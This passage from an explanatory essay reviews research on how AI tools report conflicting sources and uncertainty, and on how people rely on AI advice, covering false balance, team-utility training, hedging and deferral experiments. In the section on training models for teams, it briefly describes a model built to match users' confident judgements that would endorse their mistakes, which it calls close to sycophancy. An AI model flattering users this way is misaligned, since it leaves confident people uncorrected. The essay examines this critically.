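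The 36% figure may be too low. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, repeated much of the experiment with the same model, without reasoning, and judged 82% of its ordinary replies to disputed questions suitable. Their judge was also Gemini 2.5 Flash, but with different instructions. Both teams checked their judge against people on 100 answers and found about 90% agreement. That agreement is weaker evidence for the later study's judge, because about 90% of the checked answers in that study were suitable, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with people about as often. It therefore remains unclear how badly models handle disputed questions by default. In both studies, knowing the correct type helped.

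Identifying the type of conflict is the hard part. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so correctly 65% of the time in the original study, and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 70% in the later one. Removing the publication dates barely affected its ability to spot outdated information. Khatri and colleagues think models rely instead on cues in the text, such as the word "former" or the phrase "as of".

They also took 96 questions whose sources agreed and rewrote one source to state a plausible falsehood. Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly labelled 52% of these as misinformation but detected no conflict in 28%. It also reported a conflict in a quarter of the unaltered sets. Because the labels are so unreliable, they improve the final answer only slightly. Giving the answering model a predicted conflict type raised the share of suitable replies from 88% to 92% according to one judge, while a second judge found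 no improvement.

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained four open models to judge every document, name the type of conflict and only then answer or refuse. The training greatly improved the models' decisions about whether the documents supported any answer. Scores for refusing correctly rose from at most 0.43 to at least 0.83, where 1 is perfect. The models' handling of the different conflict types improved much less, with changes between −0.03 and +0.13 on a similar scale, and the automatic judges agreed only moderately with people on that measure.

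### False balance

A reply has false balance if it presents two positions as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. Any tool that reports disagreements runs this risk, but some would say it's worth taking. The agents in the supplier test usually chose badly, and a model often can't tell which source is wrong when the user may know. The county engineer may remember that one of the inspection firms has missed cracks before, but can use that knowledge only if the reply names both firms. Leaving out the conflict would shorten the reply by only a sentence and could lead to the loss of a bridge.

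But readers reasonably take a claim's mention to mean that it deserves attention. If a tool reports every stray date for the Titanic's departure, its warnings become as uninformative as those of CalBrief, the system that graded almost every research finding too low. A rule of always giving both sides would also be easy to exploit, because anyone could make a settled question look open by publishing one plausible page. Mishra and colleagues add that refusing to answer whenever sources disagree is no better than false confidence, because a properly limited answer is often still possible.

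The better argument is for treating different sources differently. When a figure is out of date, the reply should lead with the current one, and it needs to mention the old one only if the user is likely to see it elsewhere and be confused. A weak source, such as an anonymous post that contradicts delivery records, should not get equal space. But if its claim is prominent or the stakes are high, the reply should mention it and explain why the records outweigh it, because otherwise the user could not spot a mistake in that judgement.

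When sources honestly disagree, a tool needs to give a fuller account of the dispute, but a neutral account isn't always enough. Cattan and colleagues put "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" in the same category as "Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?" Evidence can't settle the first question, so a neutral summary of the main views is about the best a tool can do. On the second, some trials are larger and better designed than others, so a summary that gives a small trial the same weight as a large one creates false balance even if it describes both accurately.

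Counting sources won't settle such questions either. Ten pages that repeat one press release should count as one source, but ConflictScore and EvidentialRAG would count them as ten. Neither method considers reliability in its standard form. When Liu and colleagues had a model first assess how trustworthy the documents were, one model's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose only from 85.0% to 85.2%.

The two bridge reports could fit several of these categories. The agreeable reply at the start favoured the June report because it was more recent. That would be right for a count of countries, but fatigue cracks don't go away without repair. If someone repaired the girders between March and June, the March report is out of date. Otherwise the later date doesn't resolve the conflict, and one of the firms may be wrong. The June inspectors may also have seen the cracks and considered them harmless, in which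 case the experts disagree about how serious they are. A good reply would make clear to the engineer that the reports conflict, that the June date matters only if there was a repair, and that the quickest things to check this evening are the county's maintenance log and whether the June report mentions the cracks.

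## Optimising the joint result of the tool and its user

Hospitals and counties care about the decisions their staff make with a tool, and these can be better or worse than the tool's own answers. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021) propose training a tool to optimise the result that it and its user achieve together. They argue that a slightly less accurate tool can lead to better decisions if its user can tell when to rely on it.

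### When to accept advice

In their model, the user sees a recommendation and the tool's confidence in it, then either accepts the recommendation or ignores it and solves the case alone. A right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses β points. Solving a case alone also subtracts λ points for the time and effort it takes.

Accepting a recommendation that has a probability *q* of being right earns *q* − (1 − *q*)β on average. A user who is right with probability *a* earns *a* − (1 − *a*)β − λ by solving the case. Accepting is at least as good when

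*q* ≥ *a* − λ/(1 + β).

For example, if the user is right 90% of the time and loses 1 point for a mistake and 0.2 points for solving a case themselves, they should accept any recommendation with at least 80% confidence. The threshold falls as the deduction for solving a case increases. It rises towards the user's own accuracy as mistakes become more serious.

When the tool's confidence is below the threshold, its accuracy has no effect on the result, because the user ignores its advice. Ordinary training still optimises the tool for those cases. Bansal and colleagues instead train it to maximise the team's expected utility, the average number of points that the tool and its user should earn together. Training can then make the tool less accurate where the user would overrule it in order to make it right and confident more often elsewhere. The researchers assume in their model that users trust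 the stated confidence, apply the threshold exactly and are equally accurate on every case.

### Two tools and 100 cases

Suppose tool A is right on 90 cases out of 100 but gives no indication of which ones. Tool B is right on 99% of 70 cases and 52% of the other 30, which it flags as doubtful. B gets about 85 right on its own. The person using either tool has a 90% chance of being right on any case.

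With tool A, the person has no reason to check one case rather than another. Accepting every answer gives 90 right decisions. Solving every case alone also gives 90 but takes far more work. With tool B, the person can accept the 70 unflagged answers, of which 69.3 are right on average, and solve the 30 flagged cases, getting 27 right. The total is about 96 right decisions, six more than with tool A, although tool A is more accurate.

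Those extra right decisions take 30 checks, or nearly five checks each. Tool B is therefore better only when a check takes less than about 21% of the time or money lost to a mistake. If a mistake takes ten hours to put right, the limit is about two hours per check. Between 21% and 38%, B's user should still check the flagged cases, but would have done better with tool A. Above 38%, even flagged cases aren't worth checking, and tool A is better by 90 right decisions to 85.

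B's advantage also disappears if people find the flagged cases hard. Even if checking is free, they must get at least 69% of those cases right for B's team to match A's.

People may also ignore the flags. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. The table shows how different user habits would affect the result with tool B.

| What the person does | Cases solved alone | Right decisions out of 100 |
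|---|---|---|
| Solves every flagged case | 30 | 96.3 |
| Solves half of the flagged cases | 15 | 90.6 |
| Solves 30 cases picked at random | 30 | 86.4 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 84.9 |
| Solves everything | 100 | 90.0 |

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two losses, one from relying on a tool too much or too little and the other from failing to tell good advice from bad. Someone who picks 30 cases at random to solve themselves relies on tool B as often as they should, but makes ten fewer right decisions than if they had checked the right cases.

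### What training for the team achieved

Bansal and colleagues tried their method on four real datasets, covering loans, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital, and on two artificial ones. They trained two kinds of model on each. No people took part. In the main experiment, a simulated user accepted any recommendation with at least 75% confidence and solved the other cases itself, always correctly, but lost half a point each time it did so.

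The team's expected utility was higher than with ordinary training in 10 of the 12 comparisons. But the points the team would actually have earned were lower in nine, including all eight on real data. For example, the simpler model's expected utility for hospital deaths rose from 0.694 to 0.760, while the points earned fell from 0.800 to 0.765 per case.

The researchers attribute this to the familiar gap between a proxy and its goal. Their formula probably contributes, because it scores an accepted recommendation by the probability the model gave to the true answer, not by whether the recommendation was right. If a model makes ten recommendations with 80% confidence and eight are right, a user who accepts them all earns 8 − 2 = 6 points, but the formula gives only 3.6. A user who solves all ten alone earns 5. Training can therefore push the model to leave cases to the user even when the user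 would do better to accept its recommendations.

The credit-risk results look like an extreme case of this. After training, the simpler model was uncertain about everyone, so the user solved every case and the team's earnings fell from 0.575 points per case to 0.5. *Optimizing AI for Teamwork* (2020), an earlier version of the work, used a logarithmic form of the objective and reported gains of at most 0.018 on real data. These results don't refute the argument that the most accurate tool may not be the best partner, but the training method needs work.

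*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) assumes less obedient users, who follow their own judgement when they feel sure. When they feel unsure, the chance that they accept the tool's advice equals the share of their confident judgements that the tool agreed with. If the tool contradicts them on 20% of the cases they feel sure about, they will therefore accept its advice on only 80% of the others. A single AI model has to trade accuracy where users need help against the agreement that keeps their trust.

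Another approach is to train two models, one to match the user's confident judgements and one to be accurate where the user is unsure, and choose between them case by case. On an image-recognition test built from real data about people's accuracy and confidence, this raised the team's accuracy by up to 9% over a standard model and 6% over a single model trained for the team.

The model that matches the user will also endorse the user's confident mistakes, which is close to sycophancy. This does no harm in the simulation because confident users there never change their minds, but real ones sometimes do. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of the person's confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58, so someone with an even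 chance of switching would have about a 37% chance if they were one point more confident. A tool that stopped contradicting confident people would no longer correct those who would have changed their minds.

### How people use numbers

Tool B's flags are useful only if people act on them, and experiments with displayed probabilities have had mixed results. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023), 201 people tried to identify plants and animals in pictures. They chose among six labels, first alone and then with an AI's ranking of the labels. Those who saw only the ranking were right 52% of the time, compared with 57% for those who also saw the AI's probability for each label, with a coloured bar.

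That is an improvement, but always taking the AI's first choice would have given 59%. The participants knew more about animals than plants. With the probabilities, they were right on 63% of animals, against 62% for the AI, and on 53% of plants, against 58% for the AI. The one-point lead on animals is too small to mean much, but the contrast between animals and plants suggests that people need some knowledge of their own to make good use of a tool's probabilities.

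*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people shown confidence scores accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions still didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. This is the 69% condition from the two-tool example.

A newer experiment found no gain in accuracy from any of three ways of showing uncertainty. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. People could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no information about uncertainty, and the others saw it for the whole answer, for each step of the argument or for each word.

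| Display | Final answers right | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% |
| Whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Each step | 64.6% | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% |
| Each word | 64.8% | 73.0% | No significant change | No significant change |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. Shading doubtful words made people agree with the AI more often, although half of its answers were wrong. Showing doubt step by step led them to check less. The researchers suggest that people felt they could judge reliability from the diagram of the argument. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool seemed to have summarised everything important.

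The experiment used the sort of overconfident figures that models commonly produce, so it is weak evidence about a well-calibrated tool. With 48 people per group, it could also have missed a modest effect. But developers who add a confidence display to an ordinary model should expect a similar result.

Better calibration may not be enough either. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024), members of the public judged 15 pictures of moles with an AI that was right on 12. Some saw the AI's raw confidence as a percentage, some saw a calibrated percentage, and some saw the calibrated figure as a frequency, which would express 90% as "nine out of ten similar cases". The calibrated percentage had no significant advantage over the raw one. The frequency helped people adjust their reliance on the AI and made them less inclined to favour their first guess.

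Whether to show uncertainty as numbers or symbols seems to depend on the case. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, had 104 people pick replies to customers' emails from a list that an AI had ranked. One group saw decimals and the other traffic lights. In two of the ten emails, the correct reply was ranked second.

In one of these emails, the top reply scored 0.50 and the correct one 0.24, which the traffic lights showed as yellow and red. With decimals, 51 of 53 people chose correctly, compared with 43 of 51 with traffic lights, perhaps because red looked like a warning against the right answer. In the other email, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and both lights were yellow. This time 45 of 51 people chose correctly with traffic lights, compared with 35 of 53 with decimals. The matching colours may have prompted people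 to compare the two replies, whereas decimals show which one scored higher. Two emails are too few to establish a rule, and the groups also differed on an email where the AI was right, which the researchers could not explain.

### How people use words

Most chatbots express doubt in words, and small differences in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 88% of the time when it opened with "I'm sure it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". If a tool attaches the last phrase to answers with a 60% chance of being right, users will discard most of them.

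*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared how well models' internal probabilities and people reading the models' explanations could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' probabilities distinguished the two fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78, while the estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors.

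The researchers then had the models write explanations that began by saying they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. They analysed only the responses in which this wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Readers' estimates became better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more reliably. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because most participants knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model's answers. When people in these experiments overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

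Microsoft's design guidance recommends expressing doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but it seems…". It draws on a 2024 experiment in which 404 people answered hard yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Most also had answers from an AI that was right half the time. People without the AI were right 74% of the time, while those who saw its answers without hedges were right 64% of the time. When half of the AI's answers opened with first-person doubt, people were right 73% of the time. With an impersonal version, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems…", they were right 68% of the time, which was not significantly better than with no hedge.

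This is one of the clearer successes for verbal hedges, but the researchers placed the hedges at random, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong. The hedges helped by making people rely less on a poor tool. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* also cites a study in which hedging reduced acceptance without making people more accurate, as one would expect if general caution leads people to reject right answers along with wrong ones.

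### When the tool hands a case back

A tool can avoid the problem of wording by withholding doubtful advice. Simulations of this usually assume, as the two-tool example does, that people then decide as well as they would have without a tool. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians, who treated patients with acute respiratory failure. This condition can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these, and an AI scored the likelihood of each cause separately.

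When the AI's predictions were wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 50% of the time after seeing them, compared with 62% without AI. In another group, the tool hid those predictions and showed a message that it deferred to the clinician. This restored part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians left more conditions untreated than without AI. The effect was especially strong among those who had not used AI in their practice.

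The clinicians had ticked a box confirming that a hidden prediction could be for or against the condition. Some may still have taken the missing score as a sign that the condition was unlikely, particularly as the same screen showed scores for the other causes. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment for these patients. They also used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so a real tool, which would not have them, would probably do worse. The assumption that people will solve flagged cases as well as they do when working alone therefore needs testing with the flag in place.

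### Agreement and influence

Many studies measure reliance by how often people agree with a tool, but this reveals little about whether the tool helped. Suppose two doctors each agree with a tool on 81 cases out of 100. The first had already reached the same answer every time, while the second changed 20 diagnoses after seeing the tool's advice. The agreement rate doesn't show that the tool affected only the second doctor's decisions, or whether those changes were improvements.

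In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) developed measures that compare a person's first answer, the tool's advice and the final answer. They applied these measures to four medical studies that covered MRI scans, heart traces, X-rays and endoscopy, and included 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Agreement reached 81%, but the tools' influence on the quality of decisions varied widely and was highest for X-rays, with an index of 0.27.

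For MRI scans, the main problem was under-reliance on the tool. The researchers measure "self-anchoring" as the odds that a clinician keeps a wrong answer despite correct advice, divided by the odds that correct advice fixes it. The MRI figure was 6.94. If clinicians kept a wrong answer in 20 of every 100 decisions, that ratio would mean that the tool corrected only three or four. A display that made those clinicians more sceptical would address the wrong error. The same tool might need to show a warning to a trainee who accepts all its advice, but a stronger argument to a specialist who rejects it.

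### The case against showing uncertainty

Developers have reasons to leave uncertainty out of a tool's output. Interpreting a probability takes effort, and people who use a tool to save time may resent that effort. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), showing the uncertainty in a forecast frustrated users and made them less confident in their decisions. Adding information about the forecast's past performance did not significantly help.

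People may also take little notice of an AI's confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, and that the quality of its explanation mattered more. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about a quarter of a point more confident in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI was more certain. Explaining the uncertainty made no difference to their confidence.

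The most serious objection is that expressing doubt leads people to reject good advice. A tool that is right 90% of the time gives nine right answers that a hedge might lead people to reject for each wrong one it might help them catch. In the 2024 experiment with medical questions, an impersonal hedge lowered people's accuracy from 95% to 83% when the AI was right and raised it from 33% to 48% when the AI was wrong. If people responded in the same way to a tool that was right 90% of the time, adding this hedge to every answer would lead to roughly nine fewer right decisions in 100.

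But the same figures show when a hedge is worth adding. The first-person version lowered accuracy by only 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 when it was wrong, so this hedge should help if fewer than about three quarters of the hedged answers are right. For the impersonal version, the limit is about 57%. Tool B's flagged answers, 52% of which are right, fall below both limits, while tool A's answers are above both. These limits come from an exploratory analysis of one experiment, and people would probably learn to treat a better tool differently, but they suggest that a developer should reserve hedges for answers that are substantially more likely than usual to be wrong. That requires a tool that discriminates well between right and wrong answers, which the training methods described earlier can improve.

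The extra effort can also be modest. In the medical experiment, participants spent about the same average time per question with and without hedges. Lower confidence also doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions. In the nurse-scheduling study, confidence was not significantly related to performance. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites a study in which appropriately expressed uncertainty increased trust, satisfaction and performance compared with too little or too much confidence.

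Leaving out uncertainty also causes problems, as it did for the clinicians who saw wrong predictions without a warning. The evidence supports showing uncertainty to people who can act on it because they know the subject, can look up the answer or can order a test. The county engineer, for example, could check the maintenance log if the tool flagged the bridge's rating as uncertain. For people with no better source than the tool, a more accurate tool will usually help more than one that shows its uncertainty more clearly, unless they can wait or ask an expert.

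The best format is less certain. Frequencies are a reasonable choice for members of the public, although Markus and colleagues note that studies disagree about whether they work better than percentages. Some evidence supports showing the probability of each option in a ranked list. Shading individual words did not make people more accurate on the medical questions that Villavicencio and colleagues used, but it may work better for other tasks. Cao and colleagues found that people who were more familiar with statistics were more likely to switch to the AI's suggestion, so a display that suits analysts may not suit patients.

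Microsoft itself warns that such measures can backfire and advises testing them with a system's actual users. A hospital could do this by randomly assigning staff to use the tool with the display, use it without the display, or work without the tool. It should record each person's first and final answers, and count separately how often they corrected the tool's mistakes and how often they rejected its right answers. A display could increase both, and overall accuracy might not show it.
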